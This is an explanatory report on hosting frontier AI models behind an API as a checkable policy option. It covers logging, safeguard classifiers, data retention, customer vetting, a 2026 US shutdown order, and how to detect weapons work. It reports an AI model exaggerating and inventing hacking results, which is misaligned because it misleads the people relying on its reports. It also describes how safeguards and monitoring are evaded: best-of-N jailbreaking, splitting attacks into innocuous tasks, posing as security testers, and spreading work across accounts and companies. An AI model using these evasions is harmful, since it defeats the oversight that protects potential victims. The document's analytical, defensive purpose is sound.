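# Hosted access to powerful AI models as a verifiable alternative to weight controls and end-use bans

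## What is hosted access, and which two policies does it lie between?

Hosted access lets customers use an artificial intelligence (AI) model without receiving a copy of it. The model stays on servers controlled by the host, the company that runs it and answers requests. The host may be the model's developer or a cloud platform. Customers reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Commercial chatbots work this way. Because every request passes through the host's machines, the host can keep a record, refuse an answer or close an account.

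That position has drawn interest from people who worry that the most capable models could help a weapons programme or a hacking group. Governments have two more familiar ways to deal with a dangerous technology. They can control who gets it, which for AI means weight controls, or rules on who may receive, store or export a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. They can also impose end-use bans, which forbid particular uses and users, whatever the model. Some people see hosted access as a middle path between the two that an outsider, perhaps even a rival government, could check.

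### Weights, requests and copies

A model is a computer program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule, describes how such a program becomes useful. Developers first design its structure, which produces meaningless output until it is trained. They then train it by feeding in large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Competitors can often find the structure in published work or reconstruct it. The weights are harder to obtain, because reproducing them means paying for the training again. But the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

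When a customer uses a model through an API, the model's weights stay on the host's servers. The customer's program sends text and a key that identifies the account. The host's server runs the model on the text and sends back the answer. The customer sees this output but not the weights. Because the host handles both the question and the answer, it can link them to the account.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, to add a skill or remove a behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model as they please. A host can also sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer supplies the examples and the host trains the model on its own machines.

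Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Such a model can also be hosted. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compares what the two routes cost in early 2025 for DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Running it on one's own hardware took eight Nvidia H200 processors at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before paying for servers. Through DeepSeek's API, a customer paid at most $0.27 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $1.10 per million tokens of output. The price of the eight processors would have bought more than 200 billion tokens of output.

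So most people will choose the API, and the host will see what they do. Someone who buys the processors instead gets a version of the model that never changes, unlimited fine-tuning, and privacy. Solaiman and colleagues note that malicious users get the same privacy, so nobody can monitor them. A price of a quarter of a million dollars might deter a student but probably not a government, and anyone can avoid it by renting machines from a cloud company and loading the weights onto them. The cloud company then supplies the chips but does not run the model, so it is not a host in the sense used here.

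Hosting a model restrains nobody if its weights are also public, because a customer the host turns away can download the model. Hosting works as a control only while nobody else has the weights and no downloadable model can do the same work.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this way of deploying AI its name. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, wrote it amid a debate over "publication norms", in which researchers asked which parts of a potentially harmful AI project they should publish. He thought the debate had overlooked that a model is a tool as well as information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy. A developer can let people use a tool without giving away its design.

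Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model cannot limit people to harmless uses. A government can reveal how many warheads it has and conceal where they are, but the same know-how serves both good and bad uses of a model. Users either know too little to run it at all or know enough to do anything with it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs its makers considered often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online, and those who did had the whole chatbot. Developers also cannot take back what they publish, and recipients can pass it on.

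Shevlane's alternative, structured access, needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Developers can build them into the software, for instance by training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, or into the procedure for getting access. A developer who does not want a language model making medical diagnoses can vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses, rather than remove medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the model, or building another, to escape the use controls. Without them, use controls offer little protection, because a user with the weights can retrain the model to remove the restrictions.

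In principle, a developer could do all this with software on the customer's own computer. Shevlane reviews methods for it, such as encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or making the model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. He calls the effort an uphill struggle. The same aims are much easier to reach on a server, because the customer has no copy to tamper with, and the host can watch for violations, set quotas and change the rules as it learns. Similarly, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen each order before filling it.

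*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's short summary of the argument for hosted access, connects it to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects become clear, they are already irreversible. A host that discovers serious harm can restrict or end access. This seems to be an advantage that only hosting offers, over both copycat products and published weights.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. It should read: "A developer that has published its weights has no such option."]

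An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane takes this objection seriously, but replies that open release lets each user do as they like with the model without giving them any control over what others do with it. Sharing that control more widely would require governments or independent bodies to set the rules that hosts follow. This reply is fair within a single country. It helps less between rival states, since one state has little reason to trust a host merely because the other's government oversees it.

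### Between open and closed

Solaiman and colleagues describe release as a gradient from fully open to fully closed, and developers have chosen various points along it. OpenAI at first published only the smaller versions of its GPT-2 model because it believed they would be less useful for fake news. It kept GPT-3 on its own servers and offered an API, later adding fine-tuning. DeepMind initially gave biologists some of its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about coronavirus proteins, but no interface to the model. A host can also vary access by customer, for example by giving vetted researchers deeper access than paying businesses. "Hosted" therefore covers many arrangements, some of which expose much more of a model than others.

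### Controlling who holds the weights

The clearest example of a weight control is the US rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, chose as a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reports that the agency believed no existing model yet met the criteria. Licence applications would face a presumption of denial if the buyer was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, according to the rule's text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

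The control exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models that had taken less training than the most capable published model would need, so it would loosen as open-weight models improved. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed no new restrictions on APIs. Its stated strategy was to guard the physical location of the weights while letting foreigners keep using the models remotely, so weight controls and hosted access were parts of one plan.

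On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its officers not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule formally removed it effective 19 November 2026.

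A weight control has the advantage of acting before any misuse, without requiring judgement about a customer's intentions. Its weakness is that files are easy to copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed that stolen weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantaneously. Unlike stealing chips, copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the declared copy well guarded learns nothing about undeclared ones.

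### Forbidding the use

End-use bans target harmful uses. Part 744 of the US export regulations, for example, restricts exports according to who will use an item and what for. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this approach to AI training. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS warned that supplying advanced chips to data centres that train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries raises a red flag for possible weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses.

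Such a ban can cover every model, including those that anyone can download, without restricting ordinary work. But enforcing it requires finding out what the user is doing. The November 2026 rule shows how regulators handle this problem. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a licence requirement that applies when a supplier has "knowledge" that its chips will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other places. Suppliers must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. The requirement depends on who owns the customer, which paperwork can at least partly establish, though it is much harder to document what the customer does with the computing.

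Companies also write end-use bans, as usage policies. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, prohibited others, such as spam, and left sensitive cases for individual review. OpenAI could enforce these rules because it ran the model. A developer that attaches the same rules to downloadable weights can't monitor use in the same way, and users can remove any safeguards that came with the weights. Tech Brew suggests this is probably one reason a 2026 White House scheme for reviewing models before release covers only closed ones.

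Export law can also restrict hosted access to a model, even if the model's weights never cross a border. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a US order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models. It shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

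### The middle-path claim

Hosted access borrows from both policies. It keeps the weights in few hands, and it applies rules to uses that the host is in a position to observe. The claim that this amounts to a verifiable middle path depends on three links, and it fails if any one of them breaks:

1. The weights stay put. Nobody steals or leaks them, and customers cannot get much the same capability by training a model of their own on the host's answers.
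2. The host sees the use. Its records show who is really asking, and reveal enough about the purpose to separate forbidden work from permitted work.
3. An outsider can check both. A foreign government, say, can confirm where the weights are and what the model has been doing without taking the host's word for it.

Shevlane's argument applies mainly to the first two links, since he was writing for developers who wanted to restrain their users. An agreement between states would also have to restrain the host. An inspector who read the host's log would still need some way to establish that it was complete, and that the host was not running a second, unlogged copy of the model for its own country's armed forces.

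## What can the host of a model record, refuse and withdraw?

An inspector needs to know what goes into a host's log before judging whether it is complete. Hosts put each request through a series of checks, most of which leave a record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to govern AI models while people are using them, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Fifteen use technology that at least one major provider already sells or runs. But Ansari adds that they work only if the host cooperates and the user has low to medium skill and resources.

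### One request, from login to answer

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, to look for security flaws in some code. The host checks the account key and can refuse the request immediately if it has closed the account or the customer has not paid. It also holds the customer's account details, billing information and usage statistics. All four companies in Ansari's survey can trace a request to an account, though Ansari distinguishes this from banks' fuller identity checks. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances. The host therefore knows which account sent the request, but someone other than the registered customer may be using it, as the trade in resold accounts shows.

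The host can also set a rate limit, a cap on how much one customer can use. OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute and per day. To apply these limits, the host must count each customer's traffic. A cap stops one account from flooding the service, but someone can get around it by using many accounts.

The text of the request then goes to safeguard classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and harmful answers during the conversation. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The idea is that a user who finds a way past the classifiers will often gain only something in the margin, such as routine debugging help, and will still be unable to get a working attack. The margin also causes more false alarms. When the classifiers block a request to Fable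 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the programmer may still get a weaker answer.

If the classifiers let the request through, Fable 5 itself may decline it, because Anthropic has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise it writes an answer, which the classifiers can also block. The host also counts the tokens that the model reads and writes, including those it uses to reason before answering. Providers need these counts for billing. The counts measure how much work the model did, but not what the work was about.

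Finally, the host makes a log entry. OpenAI states in its data terms that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the classifiers' results. An entry made after the answer has gone out cannot stop that answer, but it lets the host compare many requests later. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A single version may look unremarkable, but hundreds together reveal the attack. Anthropic argues that spying and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests. Once the host finds such a pattern, it can close the accounts and retrain its classifiers.

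Anthropic says its staff cannot normally read these retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. This protects customers against curious employees. The log would be of limited help to a foreign inspector, because it covers access to stored conversations and cannot reveal any that Anthropic never stored.

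### How long the records last

Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its logs for 30 days by default, and that Google keeps some for 90 days and others, for certain advanced models, for 60. Those figures come from copies of the providers' pages saved on 22 May 2026. Google has since cut the 60 days to 30 in its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on 30 July. The 90-day period covers only prompts that Google logs after its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt by default.

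Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets the rules for the Fable and Mythos families, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* does the same for Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to other companies' models. Together with the OpenAI and Google pages, they give these terms as of November 2026:

| Service and models | What the host keeps | How long | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days | Customers whom OpenAI approves |
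| Anthropic: Fable and Mythos | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Some Fable customers, for a limited time |
| Google Cloud: most Google models | Prompts from suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud: Fable, Mythos and recent OpenAI models | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Customers whom the model's developer approves |
| Amazon Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Traffic that classifiers flag | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers who ask |
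| Amazon Bedrock: Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Some customers, for a limited time |

The companies can keep data longer when the law requires it, and Anthropic and OpenAI also make exceptions for safety reasons. Even so, these periods suit a company looking for current abuse much better than a government checking past conduct. An inspector who visited once a year would find that the host had deleted roughly eleven months of ordinary conversations. An agreement between states would have to require hosts to keep conversations, or at least some kind of summary, for longer.

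### Zero data retention

Some customers can get zero data retention, under which the host answers a request and then keeps neither the request nor the answer. OpenAI offers this only to customers it has approved and who accept additional requirements. These customers also become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. Some functions, including fine-tuning, also store data. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from one customer for a particular model, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read the conversations that its classifiers flag.

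Under zero retention, classifiers still run on each request, but the host can't compare requests later. For this reason, Anthropic refused to allow it when Fable 5 came out and required every business customer to accept 30 days of storage. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that this rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, and that they could not opt out.

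Many customers objected, particularly in regulated industries, and both companies have since looked for a compromise. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). The customer stores conversations on its own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, where they are encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems search the conversations for patterns of misuse. When the systems find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can act on this information, but its staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

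Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to phase this in from autumn 2026 and offered eligible Fable customers zero retention in the meantime.

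This design seems good for a bank that fears a rogue employee or a stolen password, since the bank wants to catch the culprit as much as Anthropic does. It works poorly if the customer itself is the culprit, because the alert then goes to the people misusing the model, who also hold the evidence. Anthropic keeps some protection under its interim zero-retention offer. It says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, and that it may withdraw the offer in response to misuse. OpenAI's scheme gives the company somewhat more information, since it at least receives the category and severity of each alert.

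Both schemes would also make inspection by another state harder. Today an inspector could, in principle, ask one company for a month of its records. If large customers keep their own records, the inspector would have to approach each of them, and many would have good legal reasons to refuse.

### When a cloud company sells the model

Two companies can also hold records when a customer uses a model through a cloud platform. The cloud company has the customer's account, while the developer knows best what misuse of its model looks like.

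Contracts determine how much a model's host and developer share. When Fable 5 came out, AWS required Bedrock customers to opt into sharing their data with Anthropic before they could use the model. AWS says the setting lets Bedrock keep customers' data and pass it to a model's developer. If a customer who has chosen zero retention calls a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request and returns an error. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that the requirement to share data destroyed the reason for buying through Bedrock, since AWS had been a neutral broker and was now passing data to Anthropic.

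Anthropic's and Google's current pages are hard to reconcile. Anthropic says that records of Fable use on Bedrock stay in AWS and those from Google's platform stay in Google Cloud. Google says that customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must enable sharing with Anthropic. Both statements could be true if Google stores the records and Anthropic's software examines them there. Google's terms do say that both Google and the developers of these models run automated tools on the logs.

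Other contracts have given the developer no access to users' prompts. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Microsoft employee Singh (2025) said that Microsoft stored prompts to OpenAI's models on Azure for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not access them. Someone who split a project between Azure and OpenAI's own API would then have left part of the record with each company, and neither could have reviewed all of it without the other's help.

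### Different safeguards for different customers

Anthropic varies its safeguards by customer. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable to customers generally and keeps Mythos for approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes these partners as vetted and working in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Anthropic has kept this division for version 5.2 of both models, which it added to its list of covered models on 9 November 2026.

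OpenAI takes a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI would reserve the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

There are two tiers because the same skill serves attackers and defenders. A hospital's security team needs to find the flaws in its software before a criminal does, and a classifier that sees only the request may be unable to tell the team from the criminal. Vetting the customer gives the host evidence beyond the request itself.

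The public knows much less about how the vetting works. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. On its page on covered models, Anthropic tells other interested customers to contact their account team but gives no criteria for approval. It also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which gives customers more freedom to use some of its other models for security work. On Google Cloud, customers who use Claude Opus 4.7 or later within this programme must accept logging of all their prompts and answers, which Google does not require for other uses of those models.

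The US government also helped decide who could use Mythos 5. After the order of June 2026 cut off access, Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations only when the government approved this on 26 June. It then coordinated with the government over access for other partners, including foreign ones. A rival state would notice that the list of trusted customers for one of the most capable cyber models then depended partly on the US government.

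### Taking a model back

The same order shows how quickly a host can withdraw a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply shortly before 9:58pm and an error message at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS also revoked access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request.

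The shutdown order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic extended the shutdown to everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A host that knows its customers only as accounts cannot obey such an order without shutting out many people the order does not cover.

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. This explanation comes from Anthropic, which says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic also says that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5,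 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is correct, the shutdown denied attackers almost nothing that the reported technique would have given them.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding work. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

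If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have disabled downloaded copies. But even withdrawing a hosted model cannot take back the answers users already have, and users had been getting answers from Fable 5 for three days.

### What customers give up

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy even if the host never misuses the records, because anything it stores might leak or become evidence. OpenAI says it removes API conversations from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, but customers cannot predict when a court will order that. This is a particular concern for law firms and drug companies, which may be obliged to keep their material confidential.

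The new storage schemes answer much of this objection, because a company that holds its own records and keys has far less to fear from the host's staff. But customers must take some of the host's claims on trust. When OpenAI announced its scheme, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check the central claim, that the system finds patterns across conversations without anyone at OpenAI reading them. OpenAI's terms now refer to a technical white paper, which helps customers understand the design but is weaker evidence than an inspection of the running system. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers metadata and safety signals, and which countries' authorities can reach the servers.

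The host's government can also cut off foreign customers. Providers give these customers some control over where their data goes. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose among ten regions for storage, but it guarantees to run the model in the chosen region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. It may keep account and billing data elsewhere. Choosing a region would not have preserved access in June, because the order applied to foreigners in any country, and a French bank with all its records in Paris would have lost Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else.

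Anthropic could point out that its other models stayed available throughout, so customers could use those instead. It also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in law. That would make a shutdown easier to predict, but American officials would still control the process. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls, and advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

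A foreign ministry or bank that reads such advice has good reason to keep a downloadable model in reserve, even a weaker one. If enough do, demand for open-weight models will grow, and the host will see less of what people do with AI.

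## Can usage records tell weapons work from ordinary work?

Even if a host keeps every conversation for years and lets an inspector read them all, the inspector still has to decide which ones helped someone build a weapon. Sometimes this is easy because the user says so. But many engineering problems come up in both military and civilian work, and then the purpose depends on who employs the user or where the finished product will go, and the host may not know either of these.

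### Three ordinary requests

A film crew might ask a model for code that picks out a vehicle in a video and follows it from frame to frame, so that a drone can film a rally car. An attack drone needs code that does the same thing. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle using the drone's camera. Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. Its hit rate across all nine settings, some of which had camouflaged or evading vehicles, was 20%. To tell whether tracking code was meant for a weapon, an inspector who saw only the code would also need to know what the drone carries and who flies it.

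Route planning reveals even less. A user supplies a map, a list of stops and some roads to avoid, and asks for the quickest route for twelve lorries. The user can get a good route without saying whether the lorries are carrying flour or artillery shells, or whether the roads to avoid are flooded or within range of enemy guns.

Code review is similar, because a reviewer can find mistakes in software that keeps a small aircraft steady in the wind without knowing whether it is for a crop sprayer or a guided rocket. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to adapt an open-source autopilot for a rocket, with one copy of Claude writing code and another reviewing it. Such help matters more as models improve. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models a year earlier would have been worse at optimizing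 software for a drone or a missile, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The same ambiguity exists in biology. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project would identify viral genes that shut down one of the body's defences and confirm that deleting such a gene weakens the virus in mice. This knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to shut down that defence. Claude finished the draft in about an hour, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block it.

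Even a user's honest answer might not show whether the work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. If they had used a chatbot, its logs would have contained many sincere descriptions of peaceful work.

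### When users reveal the purpose

In practice, many users reveal what they are doing. Anthropic's report covers six operations involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A Russia-based team building a swarm of attack drones trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted the targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and repeatedly used a point in Donetsk as its demonstration target. A user in China building radar-jamming software changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. After its test rocket apparently failed, the Yemeni group returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

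This work is easy to distinguish from crop spraying. Anthropic notes that governments and United Nations panels have traditionally had to piece together such weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, so a host's records can be a valuable addition.

But these cases are a skewed sample, because a team that never mentioned a target would be harder to catch and so less likely to appear in the report. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. The cases show that records can expose weapons work, but we cannot estimate from them how much goes unnoticed.

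Some users also lie. A user in China designing a defence against torpedoes claimed to work for a manufacturer in the US defence sector. A procurement manager in Moscow, buying magnetic sensors through a Chinese distributor, said they were for biomedical research. Anthropic found his requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches "individually mundane". But he also had Claude write briefings for his director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. If he had written the briefings himself, his log would have looked much more like an ordinary purchasing department's.

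Evidence from outside the log often helps, and an inspector with the log alone would not have it. OpenAI began investigating a group of Cambodian fraudsters after a tip from WhatsApp (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). OpenAI (2025) linked another set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because they had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. Anthropic did not name the group in Yemen, but The New York Times concluded from the context that it was the Houthi militia (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

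### The arithmetic of false alarms

Nobody can read every conversation, so a host relies on software to choose which accounts people should examine. Because prohibited users are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose a host has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are used for prohibited work, and its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It will flag 90 accounts correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will be ones used for prohibited work.

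The table compares this detector with one that produces a tenth as many false positives. The figures assume that each flag takes a reviewer two hours, at $100 an hour.

| Ordinary accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | About 8% | $218,000 |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | About 47% | $38,000 |

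A large company could easily afford either sum. But two hours may be enough only to dismiss the obvious mistakes. If each flag took ten working days to investigate, one person would need about 47 years to get through the worse detector's 1,090 flags and about eight years for the better detector's 190. Each detector would still miss ten of the 100 prohibited accounts.

The results also depend on how many prohibited accounts there are, which nobody knows. If there were 10 instead of 100, the worse detector would flag about 1,009 accounts, of which nine, or less than 1%, would be prohibited.

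A host could run a second test on the accounts that the first one flags. Suppose this test also catches 90% of the prohibited accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would leave 81 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so 89% of the flags would be correct. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Both will probably flag an engineer who designs rescue drones, because both use the same conversations. The second test therefore needs new information, such as the customer's employer.

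False alarms also harm customers. Reviewers would read the private conversations of about a thousand innocent people, and a host that acted on flags without review would cut those people off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic did not agree to notify users of blocked requests until they complained. Notifying users is fairer, but it also helps a weapons designer learn which wording triggers a flag.

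### Dividing a project

So far, each account has contained a whole project. A team can make detection harder by splitting its work across requests, accounts or companies.

Dividing requests among several accounts can hide a pattern that would be visible in one. Suppose a prohibited account is twice as likely as an ordinary one to make a certain kind of request. One such request is almost no evidence, but if each counts as independent evidence, twenty multiply the odds that the account is prohibited by 2^20, or about a million. If 100 in every million accounts are prohibited, the chance that this one is rises to about 99%. If the same requests are spread evenly over four accounts, the five in each multiply the odds by only 32, and the chance for each account is about 0.3%. Real requests are not independent, because innocent engineers also ask long runs of related questions. No host could therefore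 be 99% sure on such evidence, but dividing the requests would still hide the pattern.

Anthropic's cases show all three kinds of division. One Iranian user was building malware to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he broke the job into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. Eight of the Russian drone team's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so an inspector who sampled one account at random would most likely have found nothing about weapons.

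Dividing work among companies is harder to deal with, because no single host has the whole record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people OpenAI investigates may use different models at different stages of their work. One platform that Anthropic investigated served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent requests to a competitor's model when its developer expected Claude to refuse them. The Chinese user with the radar-jamming software connected it to a model on his own internal network, where no host could log anything.

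A host can recover part of the pattern by grouping accounts that seem to belong together, for example because they share a payment card or an internet address, or work on the same unusual files. Anthropic traced the account behind the orthopoxvirus application to proxies (servers that conceal where traffic comes from) that were also used by accounts it had already banned. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. By starting from the institution, Anthropic reduced a vast number of conversations to a list that a small team could study.

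Grouping accounts can also cause errors. The account with the orthopoxvirus application turned out to be a relay that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A host that treated those customers as one team might combine a student's chemistry homework with someone else's questions about rockets and mistake them for a weapons programme.

Companies can exchange information about suspicious accounts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they do. This helps once one of them has noticed something. If each company sees only a harmless fragment of the work, they would have to pool the records of customers whom nobody yet suspects, and many customers would reasonably object to that.

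### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of a divided project is a hacking campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it has caught abusing AI. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a system that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Security firms do run such tests, often with the same freely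 available tools that the hackers used. The requests did not show whether the networks' owners had agreed to the testing.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and that Claude at times handled several operations a second, far too fast for a person. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The records helped Anthropic stop the campaign, but by then the hackers had broken into a handful of their targets.

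Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Outside security researchers quoted by Ars Technica that month doubted that Claude had worked almost autonomously and asked why hackers should get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

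Their doubts were hard to settle because Anthropic published very little that others could check. Its report contains no internet addresses or samples of malicious code that a security team could compare with its own records, and Anthropic did not explain in it how it identified the Chinese state as the sponsor. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep this evidence secret, but a foreign government would have had to take the attribution on trust, and the accused government could deny it. Anthropic has since become somewhat more open, and its September 2026 report lists web domains and other technical traces for several operations.

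### What the companies count

Published ban totals are a poor measure of how much weapons work the companies find. Anthropic (2026) says it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or a surge in fake accounts, and the totals alone cannot show which.

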